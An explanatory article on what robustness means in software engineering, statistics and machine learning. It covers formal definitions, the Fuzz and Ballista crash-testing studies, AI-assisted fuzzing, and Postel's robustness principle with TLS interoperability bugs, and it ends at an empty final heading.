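# Robustness in computer science: what the term means in software, statistics and machine learning

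## What a claim of robustness has to specify

In computer science and related fields, robustness is the ability to maintain performance when something changes. Software engineers call a program robust if it copes with bad input. Statisticians call an estimate robust if it holds up when the data violate the assumptions behind it. In machine learning, where a program (the "model") gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer, researchers mostly use the word for models that stay accurate on inputs unlike the ones they learned from. Lawyers and legislators now use the word too. These groups differ on what should stay the same, what may change and how much change is acceptable, so a claim that a system is robust carries little information unless it specifies all three.

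### The software engineers' definition

The most durable definition of robustness comes from software engineering. IEEE's glossary of software terms, 610.12 (IEEE, 1990), defines it as the degree to which a system "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The international vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 kept the wording in 2010, and SEBoK, an online systems engineering handbook, still quotes it from there in *Robustness (glossary)* (2025). *Robustness of software* (Ladkin, 2020) traces the definition up to the vocabulary's 2017 edition.

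Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, emphasizes that the entry defines robustness as a degree. A degree takes values, such as 98% or "seldom", so on this reading the proper question is how robust a system is, and asking whether it is robust has at most a derivative meaning. Ladkin also doubts that stressful surroundings have much to do with software. A computer can overheat, but temperature does not change the sum of 2 and 3. That leaves invalid inputs as the condition that applies to software itself.

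An input is invalid when it falls outside what the designers declared acceptable. Ladkin gives the example of a hospital database of body temperatures. If the programmer declares a permitted range of 35 to 38 °C, the program can recognise an entry of 34 as invalid. If the declared range is 33 to 40, the program accepts 34. A nurse who measures 38 and types 36 has made a mistake, but the entry is valid under either range, so even a perfectly robust database will store it. Ladkin points to mature development methods that can achieve perfect robustness in this narrow sense. Correctly applied, they guarantee that a program never halts on a value it cannot compute with, but they do not guarantee that the temperatures are right.

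Textbook definitions are looser. Bertrand Meyer's, quoted in *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (Scaramuzza, 2025), is the ability to "react appropriately to abnormal conditions". A lecture slide from UC Irvine has "reasonably" instead of "appropriately", and applies it to circumstances that the written requirements did not anticipate. The slide is right that a tester needs "reasonable" spelled out. But on the slide's account, once someone writes down what reasonable behaviour would be, meeting that requirement is simply correctness. Robustness would then be whatever the specification left out, and nobody could test for it without turning it into correctness. This goes too far, since a specification can cover bad input, as the temperature database shows.

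### Target, modifier, domain, tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, propose a scheme for specifying a claim of robustness. They designed it for machine learning and think it may be partly useful elsewhere. They argue that "robust" always relates two things, although in ordinary speech it describes one, such as a person or a coffee machine. The *target* is what has to stay stable, and the *modifier* is what is allowed to change. They argue that applying the word also requires a *domain*, which is the set of changes the claim covers, and a *tolerance*, which is how far the target may move before the system stops counting as robust. They suggest that a model that supports clinical decisions should have a lower tolerance than one that filters email from fraudulent academic publishers.

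In symbols, slightly simplified, the target is robust if and only if

for all m ∈ D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

T is the target and M the modifier, both quantities that can take different values. D is the domain, and m is one state of the modifier within it. The expression do(M = m), borrowed from the study of causality, means that something sets the modifier to m, rather than an observer finding it there. So T | do(M = m) is the target after that intervention. The function d measures how far this is from the undisturbed T, and α is the tolerance. Because of the opening "for all", the claim is false if even one m moves the target further than α. Nobody has to carry out the interventions, as long as the target would stay within the tolerance if somebody did.

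Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, uses chest X-rays to decide whether patients have pneumonia. It is right on 92% of images at the hospital that developed it, 88% at a second hospital and 71% at a third. The target is accuracy, the modifier is the hospital that the images come from, and the buyer's tolerance is a change of 5 percentage points. If the domain contains only the second hospital, accuracy falls by 4 points and the classifier is robust. If the domain also includes the third, accuracy falls by as much as 21 points and the classifier is not robust. A buyer with a tolerance of 25 points could call it robust in both cases, so a claim of robustness should state the tolerance.

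The formula measures only the change in performance, so a classifier that is right on half the images at every hospital passes with any tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote accept this. For them, robustness is relative to the model's starting performance, and where that is poor, robustness is "the least of its problems". Read literally, the formula also penalises improvement, because a distance has no sign. An accuracy of 99% at a fourth hospital would be a change of 7 points and therefore a failure. A buyer who cares only about drops in performance has to define d to count only those.

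The domain also cannot include everything. Freiesleben and Grote cite the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory, which imply that every model performs worse under some conditions of use. No learned model can therefore be robust in the sense of the ISO definition for AI systems, which covers "any circumstances". Someone has to set the domain's limits, even when the perturbations (particular changes to the modifier) are random. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that random perturbations come from a domain whose size and structure a person defined, and that this domain only approximates what happens in the world.

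Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, reduce the scheme to "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", focusing on what a tester can use. They start from the popular intuition that small changes in a robust model's input produce only small changes in its output, and ask which changes count as small and which output matters. An instruction to make a system "robust to dissimilar inputs" is vague in the same way. A model may perform well on varied data from its own field but fail badly on data from another, and the instruction doesn't specify which kind to test.

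### Where the scores come from

Developers build a classifier by running a learning algorithm on labelled examples, the *training data*, and then score the finished model on examples they held back, the *test data*. The 92% in the example is a score on test data. A score on the training data would overstate the model's performance. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, call that measure "systematically over-optimistic", because a model can fit chance features of the examples it has seen. (Developers use a further portion, the validation data, to choose between versions of the model.) Developers usually make these portions by splitting one collection at random, so the portions share a *distribution*, meaning how often each kind of case occurs, such as which scanners, which ages and how many sick patients.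 Good performance on new data from the same distribution is *generalization*. The 88% and the 71% come from other distributions, and a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is a *distribution shift*. Using a model can itself cause a shift. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a model to decide who gets treated first. Patients who distrust algorithms stay away, so the model judges a different population from the one in its training data.

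An accuracy score is an average over a distribution, whereas the "for all" in Freiesleben and Grote's formula makes it a claim about the worst case. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) explains that theoretical computer scientists also consider the worst case, calling a problem hard if some instance of it is hard, even if typical instances are easy. Most machine learning works with averages.

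The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Suppose the hypothetical classifier is used at both the second and third hospitals, and the third supplies only 2% of the images. Average accuracy is then about 87.7%, a loss of 4.3 points, which is within the tolerance of 5. The classifier stays within that tolerance as long as the third hospital supplies no more than one image in seventeen, even though its accuracy for patients there is only 71%.

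Freiesleben and Grote define robustness by the worst case. They hold that every state in the domain counts equally, and that weighing states by their likelihood belongs to uncertainty quantification, which can give a favourable estimate even where an unlikely event would be devastating. They add that the probabilities of the conditions a model will meet in use are often unavailable, and a worst-case claim does not need them. However, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), training against the most damaging perturbations produces robust but overly conservative models, whereas ordinary training produces accurate but brittle ones. The paper proposes a middle course, "probabilistic robustness", which requires a model to withstand most perturbations rather than all of them.

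*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten image classifiers from RobustBench, a public benchmark for models built to withstand deliberate tampering. It compared each model's score against one family of small changes to the image with its scores when other families were included. The families differ in how the size of a change is measured. Robustness averaged over the families was 12.3 percentage points lower than the single-family score, and robustness against the worst family was 23.5 points lower.

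A figure can also be worst-case in one respect and average in another. *Robust accuracy*, the usual score in such tests, is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. For an image classifier, it takes the worst perturbation of each image and then averages over the images. As *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out, a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images easiest to attack.

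### Reliability, fault tolerance, dependability

Engineers use several terms related to robustness, each with a different meaning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a vocabulary that originated with a joint committee of 1980. Its broadest term is *dependability*, the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". One attribute of dependability is *reliability*, the continuity of correct service. The vocabulary also distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is a cause, such as a broken component or a bad instruction. An *error* is the incorrect system state that the fault produces. A *failure* occurs when the user receives something other than correct service. *Fault tolerance* is a means to dependability that involves avoiding failures when faults are present, for instance by running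 the same computation through several channels.

This scheme includes robustness. The 2004 paper defines it as "dependability with respect to external faults", in a single clause of a late passage on secondary attributes. Ladkin cites the paper for the definitions of dependability and reliability from Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing, but then writes that the group has published no explicit definition of robustness. The remark could be defended by treating the paper as the work of its four authors rather than of the group, but Ladkin does not make that distinction when quoting the paper on dependability.

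External faults originate outside the system, and Avižienis and colleagues hold that such a fault can do harm only if the system already contains a vulnerability, which is an internal fault. A crash on bad input therefore has one cause outside the system and one inside, and the engineer may control only the one inside. They also want every dependability specification to state how frequent and severe failures may be, for which classes of fault, and in which environment of use. This amounts to specifying a tolerance and a domain, as Freiesleben and Grote would nineteen years later.

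The IEEE glossary defines reliability for stated conditions and a stated period, whereas robustness concerns how a system behaves when conditions turn bad. A ticket machine is reliable but not robust if it works for ten years on the key presses its designers expected, then freezes the first time a child leans on the keypad. IEEE also distinguishes fault tolerance, which covers defects in the system's own hardware or software, from error tolerance, which covers erroneous inputs, and its entry on robustness refers to both.

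The border between robustness and generalization is harder to draw. Freiesleben and Grote regard generalization as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because it concerns a world that stays as it was during training. Researchers also use the term "out-of-distribution generalization" for worlds that change, but Freiesleben and Grote object that it leaves open which distribution the model should cope with and how large a drop in performance is acceptable. They add that it covers only performance, whereas a robustness claim can have other targets. Yet they also describe a model that fails on new data from the same source as lacking robustness to how the sample was drawn. Generalization therefore fits their formula, with the sample as the modifier. A convention about which modifiers count separates the two terms, and it is useful because good performance after a shift is less common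 than a good test score.

### From invalid inputs to perturbed models

Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, carried the engineers' definition over to learned systems. Their survey of 144 papers quotes the IEEE wording and sets out to keep its spirit. They first define correctness, E(S), as the probability that the system S gives the true answer on a future case; in practice testers estimate it by the share of test data the system gets right. They then write δ(S) for the same system after a perturbation of any of its components, which may be the data, the learning program or the software library underneath. Robustness is the difference:

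r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

For the invented X-ray classifier, r is 0.04 at the second hospital and 0.21 at the third; lower is better. The formula sets no tolerance, so robustness remains a matter of degree, as in the glossary. It also doesn't specify a domain, so the tester can choose any perturbation as δ.

The IEEE definition, however, concerns *invalid* inputs, and an X-ray from the third hospital is valid. The file has the right format and dimensions, and every pixel value lies in the permitted range. Like Ladkin's mistyped 36, and unlike the out-of-range 34, it will pass any check of types or ranges. The methods that can make ordinary software perfectly robust in the glossary's sense therefore don't help with the classifier's 21 points.

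Measuring r is also hard because E(S) requires the true answers. Testers call a means of telling whether a system's response was right an *oracle*. Zhang and colleagues note that developers of ordinary software usually know the expected output beforehand. For learned systems, somebody often has to label the cases by hand, which is slow and expensive. Local adversarial robustness, one of Zhang and colleagues' definitions, avoids this problem by requiring that a model give the same answer for an input and for every altered version of it within a fixed distance. A tester can check this without the true answers by comparing the model's answers with one another. But a model that makes the same mistake on the original and on every altered version passes, so the check measures consistency rather than correctness, although the term "robustness" is used for both.

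### One concept or an umbrella

These shifts in meaning invite an objection that Freiesleben and Grote raise against their own project. "Robustness" may be only an umbrella word for phenomena with no common structure, in which case a general theory of it has no subject. Much in the literature supports this objection. The 2022 survey *A.I. Robustness* found the notion "ill-defined" and found that researchers used even "performance", the thing that is supposed to hold steady, in many different senses. In computer vision alone, Tamponi and colleagues list uses ranging from the score on held-out test data to resistance against deliberate attack. The statistician George Box called a procedure robust if its answers are insensitive to realistic departures from ideal assumptions.

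Freiesleben and Grote answer by identifying the target and the modifier in each case. When new scanners or new patients reduce a model's accuracy, the target is performance in use and the modifier is the distribution of the data. An attacker who doctors the images changes the same modifier on purpose. In research on software that explains a model's decisions, the target is the explanation, and the modifier may be the input or the model itself. If all of these cases fit, they share a structure, and they vary because people want robustness for different purposes. Attacks matter a great deal to someone building a self-driving car but hardly at all to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) took a similar view three years earlier, attributing the differences more to what people want the word to capture than to any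 dispute about theory or evidence.

This answers the objection as stated but establishes little, because a form with four blanks fits almost any claim that one thing holds while another changes, including claims about bridges. That several kinds of robustness all fit it is weak evidence that they have the same causes or respond to the same remedies. So far, the evidence on that question favours the objector. Freiesleben and Grote themselves report that the common defences against attacks on classifiers tend to work only for certain attacks. In *Auto-ART*, models trained against one family of pixel changes were consistently weakest against another.

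## Random and exceptional input to ordinary programs: the Fuzz and Ballista experiments

The IEEE definition makes robustness a matter of degree but gives no way to measure it. Two American research projects developed ways to do so. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Barton Miller and his students fed random characters to everyday programs in a series of studies named Fuzz, which began in 1988. At Carnegie Mellon University, the Ballista project of the late 1990s called operating-system functions with values chosen to be hard to handle. Both projects counted only the crudest failures, crashes and hangs, and found many of them in mature software.

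### Random characters and Unix utilities

One of the Wisconsin researchers logged on from home on a stormy night, and rain on the telephone line kept adding stray characters to the commands. Line noise was familiar, but Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) report in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* that they were surprised when the stray characters crashed programs, including basic parts of the operating system.

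The researchers set out to reproduce the effect systematically. A program named fuzz generated random characters, and a second program passed them to software that expects a person at a terminal. They tested 88 Unix utilities, the programs that come with an operating system, such as editors, compilers and mail readers. The tests covered six versions of Unix, plus a single utility on a seventh. Each utility received several kinds of input, up to 100,000 characters long, some with unprintable characters or the zero byte and some without.

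A program counted as crashed if it terminated abnormally and left a memory dump. It counted as hung if it stopped producing output while input was still available, or kept producing output after the input had ended. Any other result was a success, whatever the program printed. In Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, the target was continued running, the modifier was the input, and the domain was this set of random streams. The paper's title uses the word "reliability", but the study measured robustness by IEEE's definitions, and the group's 2000 and 2006 papers use the word "robustness".

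The share of utilities that failed ranged from 24.5% on IBM's AIX (12 of 49) to 33.3% on a Hewlett-Packard system (25 of 75). The two most popular screen editors, vi and emacs, both failed. AIX was a commercial release that had gone through the usual testing, and its utilities failed in the same ways as those on the other systems.

The most common bugs involved arrays, which are blocks of memory of a fixed size. The utility cb, which tidies the layout of C programs, copied characters into an array until it met a particular closing character. It never checked for the end of the array, so a long enough input overwrote the memory beyond it. The standard input function gets could cause the same error, because programmers had no way to specify the array's size. The worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988 used that flaw. In the equation formatter eqn, characters outside the ordinary English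 set turned into negative numbers, which the program then used as positions in a table. The unit converter's error handler counted each arithmetic error and returned to the faulty instruction, which caused the error again in an endless loop.

Most of these bugs came from unchecked assumptions about what the input would look like. Miller and colleagues remark that experienced programmers already knew about these mistakes.

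### Thirty years of repeats

Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995), in *Fuzz Revisited*, repeated the tests on nine systems. On the seven commercial systems, 15% to 43% of the utilities failed, with an average of 23%. The failure rate was 9% on Linux, which volunteers wrote and gave away, and 6% for the free GNU utilities. To explain the difference, the researchers suggested that companies had to support more machines and older versions, that the GNU programmers were unusually skilled, and that users of free software could read the code and write to a named person who often answered. The group had published the bugs from the first study and the tools for finding them, but many of those bugs were still in the commercial releases five years later.

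In the 1995 study, the researchers also simulated a computer that had run out of memory, and almost half of the programs they tested this way crashed. This tested the "stressful environmental conditions" in IEEE's definition, which Ladkin doubted had much to do with software. They also sent random but legal mouse and keyboard events to graphical applications, and more than a quarter crashed. Legal input is valid, so under IEEE's wording those crashes were failures of correctness. The researchers could not crash any of the network services they tried.

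The Wisconsin group has now tested five systems twice:

| System | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| SunOS | 29% (1990) | 23% (1995) |
| HP-UX | 33% (1990) | 18% (1995) |
| AIX | 24% (1990) | 20% (1995) |
| Linux | 9% (1995) | 12% (2020) |
| macOS | 7% (2006) | 16% (2020) |

The early figures are those given in the 1995 paper. But the original paper gives about 25% for the Sun system, so that system may have improved only slightly.

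The last two rows come from *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021), which reports tests run in 2020. By then fuzz testing was a standard technique with much more sophisticated tools, and the group had hoped that the original method would find little. But it made 9 of 74 utilities fail on Linux, 12 of 76 on macOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD, which the group had not tested before.

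Larger inputs weaken the comparison with earlier years. Earlier studies stopped at 100,000 characters, whereas the largest files in 2020 held about 100 million. Miller and colleagues list nine utilities that failed only on inputs longer than the old maximum. Without those failures, the Linux failure rate drops to 6 of 74, or 8%, slightly below its 1995 rate. The macOS rate drops to eight or nine of 76, which is still above the 7% of 2006. The larger inputs can therefore account for the whole increase on Linux and part of the increase on macOS. The set of utilities tested had also changed, shrinking on macOS from 135 in 2006 to 76 in 2020. Miller and colleagues conclude only that "things have not gotten better".

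Miller and colleagues first point to C and C++, which leave the checking of array bounds to the programmer. Programmers still forgot these checks and still ignored the error codes that functions return. Two other causes were newer. Features had accumulated over the years in loops hundreds of lines long, and an unusual sequence of characters could leave a loop's internal state inconsistent. Three programs also crashed in code for editing the command line, a feature that developers had added to one utility after another. Some bugs dated from 1994, and Miller and colleagues believe that operating system makers could have avoided most of the failures by running such tests before each release.

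Most of this explains why utilities fail, but not why more of them fail than before, since C was just as hazardous in 1995. Some old kinds of bug, including those involving negative characters, had disappeared. *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), a teaching chapter from the same project, says that Linux and macOS got worse "for reasons that we do not understand".

The group also tested 14 utilities that programmers had rewritten in Rust, which prevents most array errors. None crashed, but three hung, whereas only one of the standard versions of the same 14 failed. One of the three, an indexing program, was still working when it reached the testers' limit of 300 seconds. Its running time grows with the square of the input, and it would have needed an estimated 155 hours to process a single line of 93 million characters. A standard calculator program also counted as hung, although it finished computing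 the square root it had been given after six hours. Whether a program counts as hung in these studies therefore depends partly on the time limit, and a longer limit would have produced fewer recorded failures.

### Ballista: building tests from parameter types

Random characters suit programs that read text, but much software consists of functions that other programs call. Each function takes a fixed number of values of particular types, called its parameters. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, wanted to test such functions without studying what each one does. The testing was meant for buyers who put ready-made components into critical systems, often without access to the source code. They cited the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 as a warning. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4 and could not handle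 the new rocket's flight conditions.

The Ballista experiments tested POSIX, a standard set of functions that Unix-like operating systems offer to programs. One of these, read(fd, buf, len), copies up to len bytes from the open file identified by the number fd into memory at the address buf. Ballista tests read in four steps.

1. The tester enters only the function's name and the types of its parameters: a file descriptor, a buffer and an integer.
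2. For each type, Ballista has a stock of test values. The 13 file descriptors include a file open for reading, one open only for writing, a file that someone has since deleted, and the meaningless number −1. The 15 buffers include properly allocated memory, memory that the program has already given back, and the null address, which points nowhere. The 16 integers include 0, 1, −1 and the largest integer the machine can hold.
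3. Ballista combines every value with every other, which gives 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 test cases.
4. For each case, it sets up the required conditions (creating the file, for instance, and opening it in the right way), makes the single call in a separate process, records what happens and clears up.

The stock of test values includes valid ones because one bad value can hide the effect of another. On several systems, the function `write` returned normally whenever the length was zero, even if the buffer address was invalid. With an ordinary length and a null address, it crashed the program. A tester who combined bad values only with other bad values could have missed the crash.

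Ballista saves work mainly by reusing test values across functions that share types. The write function takes the same three types as read, so it needs no new test values. Twenty types with a total of 190 values were enough for all 233 POSIX functions in the study, and a complete run took about three hours on a workstation. Ballista tested a sample of the possible combinations for the seven functions that had more than 5,000. The method also made failures easy to trace. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA project probes COTS software testing and hardening*, Koopman contrasted it with the randomness of earlier crash tests: "we can point to the one input that brought the system down". That was nearly always true, although one version of Digital Unix seemed to crash only after two or three consecutive calls.

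### Results on ten operating systems

Kropp and colleagues tested ten operating systems, using as many of the 233 functions as each system provided. On each system, between 42% and 63% of the functions tested failed at least one test. AIX and Irix had the smallest share of faulty functions, and QNX, a system for embedded computers, had the largest.

To compare systems, the researchers calculated a normalized failure rate. They took the percentage of failed tests for each function and averaged these percentages over all functions, including those that never failed. Otherwise a function with three parameters, and so thousands of tests, would have counted far more than a function with one. AIX and Linux had nearly equal raw failure rates, at 18.1% and 18.6% of all tests, but their normalized rates were 10.0% and 12.5%. AIX had the lowest normalized rate of the ten systems and QNX the highest,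 at 22.7%.

These rates are averages over test values that the Ballista team chose from its own experience of software defects and weighted equally. Kropp and colleagues caution that the rates do not predict how often a system fails in normal use, and that one defect can cause many failed tests. The researchers also left the worst failures, crashes of the entire machine, out of the calculation because these tended to destroy the records. On Irix, HP-UX and LynxOS, a call to one particular function caused such a crash. Irix therefore has one of the better scores in the study, 12.6%, even though an ordinary program could halt the computer with a single call. In a follow-up study, *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, Koopman and DeVale (2000) extended the tests to 15 systems and again found single calls that crashed a whole system.

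Ballista graded failures on the CRASH scale, which Koopman, Sung and colleagues had introduced in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks* a year before the 1998 study. The name is an acronym of the scale's five grades.

| Grade | What happens | Could Ballista detect it in 1998? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole system crashes or hangs | Yes |
| Restart | The process that made the call hangs | Yes |
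| Abort | The process terminates abnormally | Yes |
| Silent | The call reports no error, although it should have | No |
| Hindering | The call reports the wrong error | No |

Nearly all the recorded failures were Aborts. Linux had 11,986 of them and only nine Restarts.

### What the missing oracle costs

An automatic test normally needs an oracle based on a description of correct behaviour. Writing such a description for 233 functions would have been a large job, and for purchased software it may be impossible. Kropp and colleagues instead used an oracle they call "almost trivial": "doesn't crash, doesn't hang". The operating system reports whether a process ended abnormally, and a timer catches the hangs. This oracle is the same for every program and requires no knowledge of the right answer, so one small group could test dozens of utilities, or hundreds of functions, and compare the results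 across manufacturers.

These tests miss the failures in the last two rows of the table. A program that accepts nonsense and returns a plausible but wrong result passes. *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the project's web page at UW-Madison, states that a program need not respond sensibly and may even "quietly exit". A utility that threw away all its input and stopped would have passed every test in the Fuzz studies. Kropp and colleagues acknowledge that the functions in which Ballista found no failures may still have had Silent or Hindering ones, which they saw no way to detect without detailed information about each function.

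The same bug can crash a program on one machine and go unnoticed on another. Miller and colleagues found in the first study that the VAX tolerated reading from the null address, while many other machines stopped the program. On the VAX, a program with this mistake could therefore carry on with meaningless data. For someone who relies on the output, that may well be worse than a crash, even though Silent comes below Abort on the CRASH scale.

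### Is undefined input anybody's responsibility?

Programmers traditionally dismissed results like these as unrealistic. McVoy (2022), on a mailing list about Unix history, quotes Douglas McIlroy, an early Unix developer, recalling that Dennis Ritchie once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in a standard directory. Many crashed. Nobody was surprised and nobody fixed them, on the principle that "no real-life input looks like that".

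A more careful version of this objection starts from a function's specification, which divides possible inputs into those that should work, those that should produce an error, and those it does not mention. No response to an input in the third group violates the specification, even a crash. Ballista treats the last two groups alike. For example, longjmp and siglongjmp, which make a program continue from a given address, failed every test on Digital Unix, but Kropp and colleagues concede that POSIX does not require these functions to survive an invalid address.

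The testers reply that such cases are exceptional. Most of the other functions could plausibly have returned an error code, and even longjmp could conceivably be written to recover. They also argue that a robustness test should look for the combinations that programmers thought unimportant or impossible. The Wisconsin group pointed out that strange input does occur in practice, through noisy lines, typing errors, and users who open the wrong kind of file in an editor. A lack of complaints proves little. When the group surveyed Unix users in its own department, all but one of the respondents had met bugs that they never reported, and about two-thirds of these bugs were serious.

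The objection is right that a program can fail on undefined input without breaching its specification, so Ballista's percentages cannot be read as counts of specification violations. But IEEE's definition of robustness covers invalid input whether or not a document mentions it, and a buyer who asks how a component behaves when another component malfunctions gains little from learning that the manual doesn't define the case. Since the 1988 worm, it has also been hard to maintain that such input never occurs in practice, because an attacker can supply it deliberately.

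### Automated testing in 2025 and 2026

Fuzz testing is now routine. Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously tests open-source software, since 2016. According to *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*, the service had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs by May 2025. Modern fuzzers observe which parts of a program each input reaches and build on inputs that reach new parts. Testers usually combine them with sanitizers, which are checks added to a program that stop it as soon as it misuses memory. These checks turn some previously silent failures into crashes that a fuzzer can detect.

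Each part of a program still needs its own fuzz target, a short piece of code that passes the generated input to that part. Google (2024) reported that OSS-Fuzz had found 26 new vulnerabilities using targets that language models had written or improved, including one in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

AI systems have since begun to search for bugs directly, and the number of bugs found has risen sharply. In early 2026, Google's Chrome team built an agent on its Gemini model to search the browser's code. *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. The company AISLE states in a post that its system discovered all twelve vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced on January 27, 2026. Schneier quotes the post with approval in *AI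 Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. OSS-Fuzz had been testing OpenSSL for years, so a program can have a clean record with a fuzzer and still contain many undiscovered bugs.

The older experiments measured robustness as a failure rate, such as nine failures among 74 utilities, which can be compared with the rate for another system. A total such as Chrome's 1,072 repaired bugs shows that the search has improved and that Chrome has that many fewer bugs, but it does not measure how many remain or how likely a bad input is to trigger one.

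AI-generated bug reports have also made the crash criterion valuable again. Kilian and Ingram (2026), writing for Google in *From Finding to Fixing*, say that scanners relying only on AI agents often report bugs that do not exist, which volunteers then have to investigate. They put the false-positive rate of OSS-Fuzz near zero, because each bug it reports comes with an input that makes the program fail. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) applies the same criterion to AI models. It has 77 challenges from 43 open-source projects and scores a model by how many distinct crashes its inputs cause. Earlier benchmarks checked for one known bug and could miss a real crash elsewhere.

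Even a crash can be a false alarm if the test misuses the function it calls. *SAFuzz* (2026) criticises automatically written fuzz targets for often passing a function input that its legitimate callers would never send. The developer has a stronger case here than in the earlier dispute over undefined input, because the fault lies in the test code.

In July 2026 Google added automatic repairs to OSS-Fuzz. An AI agent, CodeMender, receives the details of a crash, looks for the cause and writes a fix. Checking that the program no longer crashes is not enough here, because a fix could stop the crash by making the function return a wrong answer. Kilian and Ingram write that the system therefore also tests the program's normal functions with every fix, and that for now Google's engineers review each fix before a project receives it.

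## Malformed input: the internet's rule of tolerance and the Cloudflare outage of 2025

IEEE's definition requires a robust program to "function correctly" on invalid input, but does not specify what counts as correct in that case. A program that receives a malformed message can tolerate the error by guessing what the sender meant and acting on that guess. It can also reject the message and continue with other work, or it can halt. The Fuzz and Ballista tests counted crashes and hangs as failures, which rules out halting but does not settle whether to tolerate or reject the message. Internet engineers have argued over that choice for more than forty years. In November 2025, two versions of the software at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large number of websites, responded differently to the same faulty file.

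### Postel's principle

Computers on the internet communicate through protocols, which are agreed rules for the form and order of messages. Engineers publish them in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. An early RFC by Jon Postel, *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (1980), specifies the packets that carry internet traffic. Postel required every program that follows the protocol to be robust, because different people would write these programs and might interpret the specification differently. A program should therefore send only well-formed packets but accept any packet it can interpret, and "not object to technical errors where the meaning is still clear". In the 1981 specification of TCP, a protocol for reliable delivery, Postel restated the rule as "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". Engineers call it the robustness principle,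 or Postel's law.

The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (RFC 1122, 1989) extended the principle to every layer of internet software. It says programmers should prepare for every conceivable error, however unlikely, because a packet containing it will arrive sooner or later. They should also assume the worst case, that the network is full of "malevolent entities" sending packets designed to do as much harm as possible. Yet the document attributes the most serious problems the internet had suffered to improbable accidents, adding that "mere human malice would never have taken so devious a course". In one of its examples, a protocol defines four error codes, and a program that receives a fifth may log it but must not break.

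The advice to accept input liberally is compatible with the advice to expect attackers only if accepting a bad packet means surviving it, not necessarily acting on it. Postel told receivers to act on a faulty packet if its meaning is clear. A 1996 statement of the internet's architectural principles did not settle whether they should, recommending that they tolerate faulty input but silently discard it when in doubt. Either way, the sender usually never learns of the mistake.

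### How a bug becomes a requirement

Thomson and Schinazi (2023) make the main case against tolerance in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, which the Internet Architecture Board published as RFC 9413. The published version is more measured than the draft it grew out of, which had the file name "draft-thomson-postel-was-wrong". Thomson and Schinazi keep the parts of the principle that protect software against defects and attacks, but they no longer consider it best practice in all scenarios to tolerate input that the specification doesn't say how to handle.

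They argue that tolerating errors makes more tolerance necessary. A faulty program works well enough when other programs accept its errors, so its developers have no reason to fix it. Once many people use it, new programs have to accept the same errors to communicate with it, and the errors become part of the protocol in practice, regardless of what the specification requires.

A browser opens a connection in TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, by sending the server a message called a ClientHello. *Implement the TLS padding extension*, by the developer wtc, describes a server program that treated any ClientHello of 256 to 511 bytes as a message in SSL 2.0, an older protocol. The connection then hung and the website did not load, even though the browser had followed the rules.

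Client developers could not repair other people's servers, so they worked around the bug in one server program by changing the length of their own messages. *A Transport Layer Security (TLS) ClientHello Padding Extension*, which became an RFC in 2015, lets a client pad its message with zeros. A 300-byte message can then go out as 512 bytes, and the faulty server responds. wtc's request concerned NSS, the encryption library that Firefox uses. Someone later proposed adding the same padding to the Go programming language's TLS library, so that its users could also reach the faulty servers.

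Thomson and Schinazi describe another bug of this kind. The specification allows a client to list its extensions, which are optional additions to the ClientHello, in any order. Some widely used servers nevertheless closed the connection if the last extension was empty, so clients had to avoid that too. The workaround for the first bug can trigger the second. Suppose a client adds an empty padding block, which still takes up four bytes for its type and length, to the end of a 508-byte ClientHello. The message is now 512 bytes long and avoids the first bug, but it ends in an empty extension and triggers the second. The padding rules permit an empty block, so a developer who followed them without knowing about the second bug could make this mistake.

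In these cases the clients tolerated the servers' faults by restricting what they sent. If browser makers had refused to do this, they would have put pressure on the servers' makers, but one that refused alone would mostly have lost users to browsers that could open the site. Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable states. If most existing programs are strict, a faulty new program fails at once and its developers have to fix it. The program survives if most are lenient, and later programs must then be lenient as well. A protocol's early implementations matter most because they determine which state it ends up in.

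Thomson and Schinazi recommend "active maintenance", in which the people who write specifications and programs keep correcting both. They also recommend what they call virtuous intolerance. When a program meets a condition that the specification does not cover, it should often stop the exchange with a fatal error and send an explanation to whoever caused it. They credit the error messages in QUIC, a newer internet protocol, with helping developers improve their software. (A server that answered every bad message from strangers could become a tool for flooding others with traffic, so they allow silent discarding there.)

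### The defence of tolerance

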